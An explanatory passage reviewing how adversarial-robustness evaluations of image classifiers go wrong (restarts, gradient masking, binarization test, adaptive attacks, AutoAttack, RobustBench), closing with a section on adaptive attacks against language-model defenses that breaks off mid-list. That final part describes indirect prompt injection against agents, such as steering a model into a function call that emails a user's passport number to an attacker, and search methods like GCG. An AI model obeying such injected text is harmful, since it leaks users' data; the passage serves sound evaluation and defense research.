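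The developers replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The drop from 27.9% to 0.6% therefore involves a change of model as well as a change of attack. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, removed this uncertainty by attacking the same models at several settings. They also tested clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two related methods that need less computation, but had to train those models themselves. The table gives accuracy on MNIST when the attack can change each pixel by up to 76.5 on the 0–255 scale. Small steps are 2.55 and large steps are 50. SPSA is an attack that doesn't use the model's gradient.

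| Training method | 40 small steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 44.8% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.9% |

The settings in the first column are the ones Mądry and colleagues used on their own classifier, converted to the 0–255 scale. They were nearly adequate for that classifier but overstated the robustness of logit squeezing by more than 65 points. Adversarial logit pairing did better than the two related defenses. On MNIST it kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, even without the usual adversarial training. However, Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether its small advantage over adversarial training came from real robustness or a more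 distorted loss.

The large effect of restarts has a simple explanation. If a search from a random point succeeds on an image with probability p, then r independent starts succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ʳ

The number of restarts that is enough for one defense can be far too small for another. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 points around some images and found that the final losses were all similar, which suggested that a few starts would be enough. But on the clean logit pairing model, Mosbach and colleagues found images where only a few of 10,000 starts reached a high loss. If each start has a 0.001 chance of success, an attack with ten starts succeeds about 1% of the time, one with 1,000 starts about 63% of the time, and one with 10,000 starts almost always.

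Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, measured how much performance attacks lose when their settings are wrong. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier by weighing the size of the change against a classification loss. It lost almost 50% of its performance when its learning rate was ten times too high or too low, and it failed completely when the error was larger. Projected gradient descent was less sensitive, but still lost a lot of performance when its steps were too small.

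The same study gives some idea of which tuning helps most. The attacks did about 4% worse with one well-chosen setting instead of eight, and 15–19% worse when repetitions were also cut from five to one. The Carlini-Wagner attack did a further 16% worse with a single setting for all six models instead of one chosen for each. Brendel and colleagues were proposing a rival attack and had a reason to stress these weaknesses, but they tuned the older attack fairly, trying up to 96 settings per model.

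### Four basic checks

An evaluator can run four simple checks before trusting any robustness figure. All of them appear in the 2019 guidance by Carlini and colleagues.

The first check is to attack the same model without its defense. Developers often make other changes to a model when they add a defense, so Carlini and colleagues advise removing only the defense. If the attack still fails, something else is obstructing it. This can happen with spiking neural networks, which pass information in brief pulses. The pulses have no useful derivative, so training relies on a smooth substitute called a surrogate gradient. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that undefended networks of one design appeared about as robust as several published defenses, and linked this to gradients that were zero for many pixels. *Adversarially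 Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) reports that attackers commonly reuse the surrogate gradient from training, which may work poorly for the attack, and recommends trying several on each image until one succeeds.

For a defense that relies on randomness, the equivalent check is to fix the random choices, confirm that the attack succeeds, and then gradually restore the randomness. However, even a weak attack can easily pass this kind of check. In the MNIST table, the default attack reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy to 0.0% but still missed most of the adversarial examples for logit squeezing.

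The next check removes the limit on the size of the change. An attacker who can alter an image without limit can replace it with a picture of something else, so the attack should succeed every time. Even a limit of 0.5 on a 0–1 pixel scale lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with changes of up to 0.7, which is impossible under an effective attack. Accuracy should also fall steadily as the limit rises. If the attack succeeds less often with a larger limit, it is failing to use the extra range.

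*Keep It Real* (2025) applied this check to defenses that compress an image before classifying it. All but one failed against a 400-step attack with a large perturbation limit. The paper attributes the remaining defense's apparent robustness to masked gradients, a broad term for gradients that mislead an attacker, and that conclusion is sound. The paper also infers from the other defenses' failures that their robustness at smaller limits is probably genuine. This argument is weaker because a large region around an image contains many adversarial examples, so a poor search may find one there yet miss the few that lie close to the image.

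The third check compares white-box and black-box attacks. An attacker with the model can do everything an attacker without it can, so a black-box attack should never do better. The published results for thermometer encoding failed this check. Adversarial examples made on another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. For similar reasons, a search with many steps should beat a single step, and neither should do worse than random guessing within the permitted region. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because a white-box attack can be stronger on average and still miss images that the black-box attack breaks.

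If a gradient-free attack such as SPSA beats the white-box attack, the white-box attack can be improved, but the defense may not be the cause of its weakness. In the MNIST table, SPSA beat the default attack on logit squeezing by more than 16 points, which should have raised suspicion. It also beat the default attack on adversarial training by 2.3 points, but there the gradients were useful and the attack only needed better settings.

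Finding that white-box attacks beat black-box ones means little if the black-box attack is weak. *Fluently Lying* (2026) studied an object detector built on a spiking network and found that white-box attacks had a strong effect, while adversarial examples from other models had almost none. It treated this as evidence against obfuscated gradients, but adversarial examples often fail to transfer simply because the two models differ. The paper leaves black-box attacks that query the detector itself, and a full adaptive evaluation, to future work.

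The last of the four checks is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack breaks more images. If it does, the attack had not converged. Carlini and colleagues found that white-box attacks on common image sets usually converge in 100 to 1,000 steps, although they cite a case that needed a million. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. This check would have shown that the 20-step evaluation of adversarial logit pairing used too few steps. It can't detect an attack that has converged on a poor solution, so the evaluator should also vary the step size and the number of restarts.

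### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

The basic checks look for signs that something has gone wrong. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* proposed a more direct test, which plants an adversarial example in a modified copy of the defense and sees whether the attack finds it. The method is called the binarization test, and for an ordinary classifier it works as follows:

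1. Take a test image and generate two sets of altered copies, one well inside the permitted region and one exactly on its edge.
2. Pass both sets through the defended classifier, stopping before its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the two sets. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Attach the new layer to the original classifier. Every copy on the edge is now an adversarial example for the test image.
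5. Run the original attack on this new classifier and record whether it finds an adversarial example.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the paper sets the pass mark at 0.95. The evaluator also tries about as many random points as the attack makes queries. If random guessing succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test was too easy. Training the last layer on more of the inner copies makes the test harder. The paper recommends starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. If the attack doesn't do so on any version, it fails the test.

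The paper applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven of the evaluations failed. One of these had reported 60.15% robust accuracy, but its attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let some of the classifier's internal statistics change during the attack. After the researchers fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted example every time and cut the defense's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

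Defenses that reject suspicious inputs need a second version of the test, because an attack could pass the first while ignoring the detector. Here the attacker must find an example that the detector does flag. The original attack on one such defense scored 0.26 on the first version and 0.63 on the second. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and lowered the defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

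Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the developers had given it the classifier's prediction instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not catch this error because the modified classifier always labels the starting image correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test harder. A failed test isn't conclusive either. Four improved attacks failed but still broke the defenses they targeted, although better attacks on those defenses may exist.

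### Looking inside the attack's run

A low test score shows that an attack is too weak, but not why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six automatic indicators, each linked to a known fault and a fix.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error | Approximate the faulty operation on the backward pass |
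| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | Average over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that is not one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps still supply 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The result fools a simplified copy but not the real defense | Attack the whole defense |
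| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

The evaluator computes the first two indicators on a few images before the attack, since a useless gradient would waste the run, and the next three from the record of the finished attack. If none of them reveals a fault and the attack still fails, the evaluator tries it without a limit on perturbation size. Silent success is a programming error, and Pintor and colleagues found it in the four most widely used attack libraries' versions of projected gradient descent.

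They tested the procedure on defenses whose evaluations were already known to be wrong. One defense had seemed to keep 48% accuracy against a ten-step attack, but 100 steps reduced this to 0%. Another, which deliberately makes the loss noisy, triggered four indicators. Averaging over the noise, returning the best image found and taking more steps lowered its accuracy from 67% to 9%, and two indicators still showed that the attack could be improved.

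No single loss worked on every defense, so an evaluator who tries only one may pick the wrong one. On a defense that produces extremely confident predictions, an automatically tuned attack with cross-entropy left 99% accuracy, while the same attack with a logit-based loss left 0%. On a defense that rejects unusual inputs, cross-entropy was better, leaving 2% accuracy compared with 20% for the logit-based loss.

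Pintor and colleagues also examined six more recent classifiers from leading venues. The automatically tuned attacks failed on at least two of ten images for every classifier, even with no limit on how much they could change the image. This casts doubt on the reported figures but can't show how far off they are.

### Why passing is not proof

These checks detect only known faults, and a defense may obstruct an attack in some other way. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs: single-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail, random sampling finds adversarial examples that the attack misses, and raising the perturbation limit doesn't make the attack more successful. They warned that the list might be incomplete, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense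 was sound.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample: parametric noise injection, a defense that adds random noise inside a network and learns during training how much to add. Its developers had checked for the five signs and found none. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 classes from ImageNet and attacked them with ten steps and five restarts, allowing changes of up to 4/255. The network without noise kept 50.9% accuracy, while one version with noise kept 60.6%. When the attacker averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%.

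The gain of almost ten points came from the noise misleading the attack. It is less certain that the noise made the network weaker than the plain one. The attack on the noisy network computed 25 times as many gradients, and a longer attack might have lowered the plain network's 50.9% too. The same pattern appeared in every version of the defense tested and in a second type of network.

Recent papers have made the checks more exact. *DRIFT* (2025) tests whether the computed gradient is correct. It moves the image a tiny distance η in a random direction v, and compares the actual change in the loss with the change that the gradient predicts:

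[L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / 2η ≈ v · ∇L(x)

The two sides agreed closely, and the paper concludes that its defense does not mask gradients. The comparison is good for finding programming errors and broken derivatives, but it covers only the area right around the image. A gradient can be correct at every point and still lead the search to a poor local optimum nearby, as happened with the bumpy losses of the logit pairing methods.

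*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026) makes no robustness claim for a result that fails any of four checks. The attack must succeed with a very large limit, match or beat SPSA, beat a random change, and do at least as much damage when the limit rises. All 50 results passed, but the last check could hardly fail because the attacker could keep the best image found under any smaller limit. When the paper ran a separate attack at each limit, the damage rose steadily in only 35 of 40 distinct cases, which shows that the search sometimes faltered. The paper reports both figures. The checks for each result used only one image.

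*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, describes gradient masking as a "still evolving" problem. It cites recent work that found incorrect gradients in defenses that clean images with diffusion models. The review found no single procedure that works for deterministic, randomized, multimodal and agent-based systems.

Carlini and colleagues called their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and noted that some of the strongest defenses don't satisfy every item. A failed check is still a reason to fix the attack before reporting results. Even if the attack passes, the evaluator has to consider how the particular defense might interfere with the attack's search. Popovic and colleagues exposed the weakness of noise injection because they knew it added noise and chose an attack that averages noise away.

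## Fitting the attack to the defense

An attack can optimize well and still be wrong for a particular defense. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, looked for this problem in thirteen published defenses. Most of the developers had already tested them with attacks they called adaptive, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen.

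These defenses had all passed peer review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Tramèr and colleagues picked defenses that each illustrated a different idea, and if they expected two to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They reported every defense they picked. The thirteen are not a random sample, so we can't estimate from the result what share of all published defenses would fail, but it does show that the failures weren't limited to one type of design.

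Tramèr et al. (2020) report that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But they found no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks for three of the thirteen defenses they studied. They broke all thirteen without new techniques, and most ended up no more robust than a baseline model. The developers of twelve defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

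### Why the original attacks fell short

Developers often took an attack that had broken an earlier defense and ran it without asking what the new defense did differently. For example, a defense called ME-Net deletes pixels at random and then reconstructs the image. Its developers appropriately used BPDA to get a gradient through the reconstruction, but they didn't average over the random deletions at each step. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier attack papers encouraged developers to reuse attacks this way by leaving out the failed attempts that led to the successful attack.

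The Mixup Inference defense mixes the input with other images and averages the classifier's outputs. The original evaluation included an attack meant to account for the randomness of the mixing, but it averaged several finished perturbations, each from an attack that had worked poorly. Tramèr and colleagues put the mixing inside the attack, so that each step used a gradient averaged over the mixed images. This lowered accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same model scored without the defense.

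Other attacks targeted the wrong part of the defense. One defense compresses an image before classifying it. Its developers attacked the classifier alone and then compressed the resulting images. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked both parts together, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended classifier. Another defense combines four scores for each class. Its developers attacked the combination, but only one score differed much between classes, and attacking that score alone brought accuracy below 5%.

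An attack can also use an unsuitable loss. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimizer may return an image that fails to fool the defense, so more steps and restarts don't help.

Sometimes the attack's settings were the main problem. Ensemble Diversity trains several networks to disagree about the less likely classes. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.01. The attacks in that evaluation took ten steps, each a tenth of the permitted change, which is barely enough to move a pixel from its original value to the limit. The table shows the results as Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack.

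| Attack on Ensemble Diversity | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, repeated three times | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| That attack repeated a few times | 0% |

The larger steps removed 22 points without increasing the attack's query budget. The developers had also reported results for several attacks, but three of them were nearly identical and shared the same weakness. A different kind of attack finally broke the defense. It starts from a badly distorted image that the classifier already misclassifies and moves back towards the original.

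### A working procedure

Tramèr and colleagues drew six themes from the thirteen cases, along with a general preference for simple attacks. An evaluator can use most of them as steps:

1. Read the paper and the code, and write down why the published attack might have failed. In a defense based on error-correcting codes, the code showed a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradient numerically unstable.
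2. Attack the whole defense with ordinary gradient descent, including any step that processes the image first. Add complications only when this fails, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed.
3. If the defense has many parts, measure which ones affect its decisions and concentrate on those.
4. Choose a goal that the search can reach more easily. It may help to aim for a particular wrong class, or to imitate the network's internal response to an ordinary image of another class.
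5. Check that a higher loss really means a stronger attack.
6. Vary the settings and the search method. If the gradient is unreliable, try an attack that uses only the model's outputs.

The evaluator then repeats the steps, using what the last attempt revealed. On the defense with error-correcting codes, removing the unstable operations and changing the loss reduced accuracy from a reported 57% to below 20%. Accuracy fell further, to under 5%, when the attack targeted each of the nine wrong classes, repeated each search five times and kept any success found along the way.

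The remaining theme is that a defense that includes adversarial training should train against a strong attack. Training against a weak one can leave the model less robust than adversarial training alone, as happened with thermometer encoding.

These are rules of thumb, and an attack can succeed without following them. The EMPIR defense takes a majority vote of three networks with different numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, although they knew this loss was inconsistent because an attacker needs only two votes. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

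### k-Winners-Take-All

In the defense k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), each layer of the network keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the network's predictions change abruptly and the gradient becomes almost useless to an attacker. The developers intended this effect. On CIFAR-10, under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255, they reported 13.1% accuracy for a normally trained k-WTA network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one.

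Their gradient attacks used 20 to 40 steps and no repetitions. For their black-box test, they made adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network and called this the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed because the best attacks of this kind usually succeed less than half the time, so they normally can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

Their main hypothesis was that an attack that queried the defended network directly would do better than one that followed its gradient. They first tried a simpler test, 400 steps of projected gradient descent. The loss swung wildly and did not reliably get worse for the classifier, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

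They then plotted the loss very close to some images, along lines that changed the input by at most 0.1%. It stayed flat for a short distance, jumped to a new level when different outputs won, and stayed flat again. The gradient gave the slope of one small plateau but no information about the jumps around it.

The final attack therefore measured the slope over a wider area. At each of 100 steps, it estimated the average gradient from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the largest permitted change. If each perturbation takes one evaluation of the network, the attack needs two million evaluations per image. Accuracy fell to 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training by itself achieves far more than 0.16%, so adding k-WTA had made the adversarially trained network less robust.

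### The Odds are Odd

*The Odds are Odd* proposed a detector that tries to reject adversarial examples. It adds random noise to an image and checks how much the logits change, on the assumption that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary images. Let z(x)ᵢ be the logit for class i, y the predicted class and δ the noise. For every other class i, the detector computes

Dᵢ = E[ z(x + δ)ᵢ − z(x + δ)ᵧ ] + [ z(x)ᵧ − z(x)ᵢ ]

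and rejects the image if any Dᵢ exceeds a threshold. The first part is large if noise often pushes the prediction towards class i. The second is large if the classifier is very confident in y. For an ordinary image the two roughly cancel, because noise hardly changes the logits.

The developers reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. They had tried an adaptive attack that combined projected gradient descent with averaging over the noise, but its success rate stayed low.

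Tramèr and colleagues found the reason by examining the two parts separately. Projected gradient descent makes the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong class, which makes the second part unusually large. Averaging over noise reduces the first part but not the excess confidence. Attacks that search for the smallest successful change have the opposite problem, because they stop just past the point where the prediction flips, and a little noise can flip it back.

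They concluded that a successful adversarial example should have ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise. Their first attempt therefore picked an ordinary image xₜ from another class and altered the original image until its logits matched those of xₜ, by minimizing

‖ z(x′) − z(xₜ) ‖²

This attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the adversarial examples with one source of noise and 10% with ten. The ten-source version did worse because it needed looser thresholds to avoid rejecting too many ordinary images.

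The final attack averaged this new loss over random noise. It still fooled the classifier every time, and the detection rate fell to 0%, lower than the rate at which the detector rejected ordinary images. The developers had averaged their loss the same way, but that loss made their adversarial examples easy to detect.

The result applies to a normally trained classifier. Matching another image's logits is harder on an adversarially trained one, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open how well the detector would work on that kind of classifier.

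### AutoAttack

A different way to deal with badly tuned attacks is to let nobody tune them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines often produced poor evaluations. They blamed the lack of a procedure that works without adjustment for every new defense, and proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

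- APGD with cross-entropy, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size
- APGD with a loss based on ratios of logits, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the prediction
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the classifier's output scores

The first three take 100 steps per run and Square Attack makes 5,000 queries.

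APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since then and the previous check left the step size unchanged. After each reduction, it returns to the best image found so far. This lets it search widely at first and make finer adjustments later, whatever the total number of steps.

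The ratio loss deals with very confident classifiers. If z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits, the basic version is

DLR = −( zᵧ − the largest wrong logit ) / ( z₁ − z₃ )

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 8 and 5. The loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4. The classifier's decisions are also unchanged, but the cross-entropy gradient now rounds to zero.

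Adjusting the step size doesn't solve that problem. *Busting the Paper Ballot* ran three iterative attacks with cross-entropy loss on one of its voting classifiers. One of them was APGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. All three left some images correctly classified, even when the attacks could change every pixel to any valid value.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 defenses from Croce and Hein's study, with perturbation limits of 8/255 or the nearly equal 0.031.

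| Defense | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Defense by Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Defense by Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-WTA | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

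Three of the four attacks fail badly on at least one of these defenses, but another of the four always works on that defense. The defense by Wang and Zhang had appeared to beat adversarial training by almost 20 points, but under the combined attacks it is 17 points worse.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic classifiers, which make no random choices. AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining classifier, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the developers of that defense had used an attack with 180 restarts that took much more computation. AutoAttack used the same settings for every defense, so these results are strong evidence that the original evaluations were too weak. They don't show how close AutoAttack's figures are to true robustness.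 Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses.

Later researchers automated more of the search. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, noticed that successful searches on a given defense tend to start in similar directions, measured by their effect on the classifier's outputs. Their attack records those directions during its first round and favours them in later ones. It also stops working on images that seem hard to break and uses the saved steps on the others. On nearly 50 defenses, it reduced accuracy further than existing methods did, using about a tenth of the steps. The attack adapts to each defense only in where it starts and how it divides its steps among images.

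### RobustBench and its entry rules

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) used AutoAttack to build a public leaderboard with more than 120 evaluations. They run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures, and they also accept results from other attacks. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows that result too.

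RobustBench excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, that make random choices, or that run an optimization loop on each input. Croce and colleagues argue that these features often obstruct standard attacks without adding much robustness, and that no standard attack works reliably against all such classifiers. The rules make the ranking more trustworthy, but they exclude many of the defenses that evaluators most need help with.

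RobustBench's rules may be too strict about randomized defenses and too loose about gradient masking. Croce and Hein had some success attacking randomized defenses with AutoAttack when they averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine cases, by more than 10 points in seven. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) also found AutoAttack very effective against randomized ensembles, including one of dissimilar models that had appeared robust to ordinary projected gradient descent. But it also found severe gradient masking in models built entirely from differentiable operations, which RobustBench's rules would not exclude.

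AutoAttack can warn of some problems. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack lowered the accuracy of k-WTA by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished, a sign that the gradient attacks were working poorly. When they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now warns users whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

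Even the extra restarts lowered accuracy less than the attack that Tramèr and colleagues had designed for k-WTA. But the two studies may have tested different trained networks, since they started from slightly different published accuracies.

### Choosing attacks for a query budget

AutoAttack's fixed design also fixes how much computing it uses. Its designers chose the four attacks by hand, whereas *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) introduced a procedure that automatically builds a combination from the same kinds of attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* goes further and builds combinations for a chosen number of queries.

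It uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. If a change of 5/255 to an image fools the classifier, the attack also succeeds on that image under any larger limit on the size of the change. One run therefore estimates accuracy at every limit, whereas AutoAttack has to run again for each one.

The selection procedure starts with no attacks. It repeatedly adds queries to whichever attack gives the largest improvement per query, averaged over 17 training models, until the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. A query here is one forward or backward pass through the model. The paper then tested the combinations on 13 other models.

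Over the whole range of limits, the largest combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models when the limit applied to each pixel separately, on 12 when it applied to the Euclidean length of the change, and on all 13 when it applied to the sum of the pixel changes. But at the single per-pixel limit that RobustBench uses, it matched or beat AutoAttack, which needed at most 6,691 queries per image, on only five models and was 0.2 points worse on average. Someone who only wants to measure accuracy at the usual per-pixel limit therefore has little reason to switch from AutoAttack.

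The new method is more useful for comparing defenses at several limits, because rankings can change with the limit. When the paper used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 defenses at different limits on Euclidean length, 17 moved by at least five places.

The paper also suggests that evaluators can save queries by rejecting a new defense early if it already looks worse after 4,000 queries than an established one does after 12,000. More queries can't make the new defense look better, so it would still rank below the established one in this benchmark. This doesn't prove that the new defense is less robust, because a stronger attack might still break the established one.

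All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so the pool has nothing like Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that worked best on k-WTA. The paper acknowledges that it can't faithfully evaluate defenses with obfuscated gradients.

### Standard suites and hand-built attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. Their evidence rules out one fixed attack for every defense, but not software that chooses or designs a different attack for each. AutoAttack automates some of what they did by hand, such as finding a better step size for Ensemble Diversity. Other parts needed someone to understand the defense. For example, AutoAttack's losses depend only on the classifier's logits, so they don't penalize detection by the detector in *The Odds are Odd*. There is separate, newer evidence on whether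 AI agents that write attacks can supply that understanding.

With a standard suite, everyone runs the same test. If two teams use AutoAttack on the same images with the same perturbation limit, the difference between their results doesn't depend on who is better at designing attacks. A hand-built attack can give a more accurate figure for one defense, but that figure may reflect weeks of expert work that no other defense received.

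The same consistency makes a suite easy to overfit. A team that tries fifty versions of a defense and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score is making the selection described in the first section, even if nobody means to cheat. Croce and colleagues invited outside attacks partly to limit this risk. They also saw a risk of overfitting in attacks, because researchers kept testing new ones on the same two well-known defenses. On one of these, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 points.

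A recent defense shows how much a standard attack suite can miss. "Ensemble everything everywhere" makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, classifies them using several layers of a network, and combines the results with CrossMax, which rescales the scores and takes a middling value for each class so that one very confident layer can't decide the outcome. The paper reported strong results under AutoAttack. It also showed that an attack with no limit on its changes could turn a blank image into something resembling the target class, which suggested that the gradients were useful.

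Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with its developers' code and found that the loss around an image was full of sharp spikes, caused largely by the random noise. The attack in the original evaluation scored 60% on the binarization test, below the 95% needed to pass. The researchers then built an attack in stages and measured accuracy on 100 images from each dataset, with changes of up to 8/255.

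| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same attack, made on a copy that replaces CrossMax with a simple average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more averaging, different step counts and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

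The largest single improvement on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax, which required knowing how the defense combined its scores. Later adjustments to the settings and loss removed another 16 points. The defense makes random choices, so RobustBench's rules would have excluded it. Its developers tested it with AutoAttack, which is unreliable for such models according to RobustBench.

In an earlier version of the study, Zhang and colleagues ran the hand-built attack in several stages and measured the permitted change from the previous stage's result instead of the original image. The total change could be ten times the limit, which made the defense look weaker than it was. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's developers, found the mistake. The corrected attack saves its final images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original images and runs them through the unmodified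 defense.

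## Attacking language-model defenses with adaptive search

AutoAttack usually gives a useful first estimate of an image classifier's robustness. No attack on language models is as reliable, and for several years most researchers who proposed defenses for these models tested them with weaker attacks. Nasr and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that these evaluations were worse than those of image defenses had been a decade earlier.

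### Why the image recipe works badly on text

Projected gradient descent changes every pixel a little at a time, but a prompt is made of tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts. GCG uses the gradient to guess which token swaps might help, then has to test them because the guesses are often wrong. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on text unreliable, because a small change of wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably, and they generally recommend searching over text directly. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Google's early trials on its own models, adding random tokens and keeping the helpful ones worked more efficiently than GCG, so the researchers dropped GCG.

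The loss is also a poor guide to whether an attack will work. Many attacks on text try to raise the probability that the model will write a chosen target, such as a function call that emails the user's passport number to the attacker. Shi and colleagues found that the average probability per token could be high even when the first few tokens, which start the function call, were very unlikely. This average also dropped when the model used different quotation marks, although the call would still have worked.

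Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, also found a mismatch between how often an attack produced its target text and how often it succeeded. Against one defense, GCG often got the model to begin its reply with the target text but succeeded less often than it did against other defenses. A different attack produced the exact target least often but still had a high success rate, because the model wrote something equivalent.

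It can be hard to tell whether an attack has succeeded. A program can check whether an agent made a forbidden function call, but deciding whether the answer to a jailbreak is harmful takes judgement. Researchers usually leave that decision to another language model, called a judge, which makes mistakes. Attacks are also slow because the target has to generate a reply to every candidate attack before the attacker can score it.

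Nasr and colleagues say these difficulties have led some researchers to reuse a fixed set of prompts that worked on earlier models, and others to run a published optimizer such as GCG with little computing power and without adapting it to the defense. A fixed set mainly tests whether the defense recognises known attacks, and the defense's developers may have trained it on similar ones. Nasr and colleagues report that defenses with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

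### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a loop with four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate texts.
2. Score each candidate by running it against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
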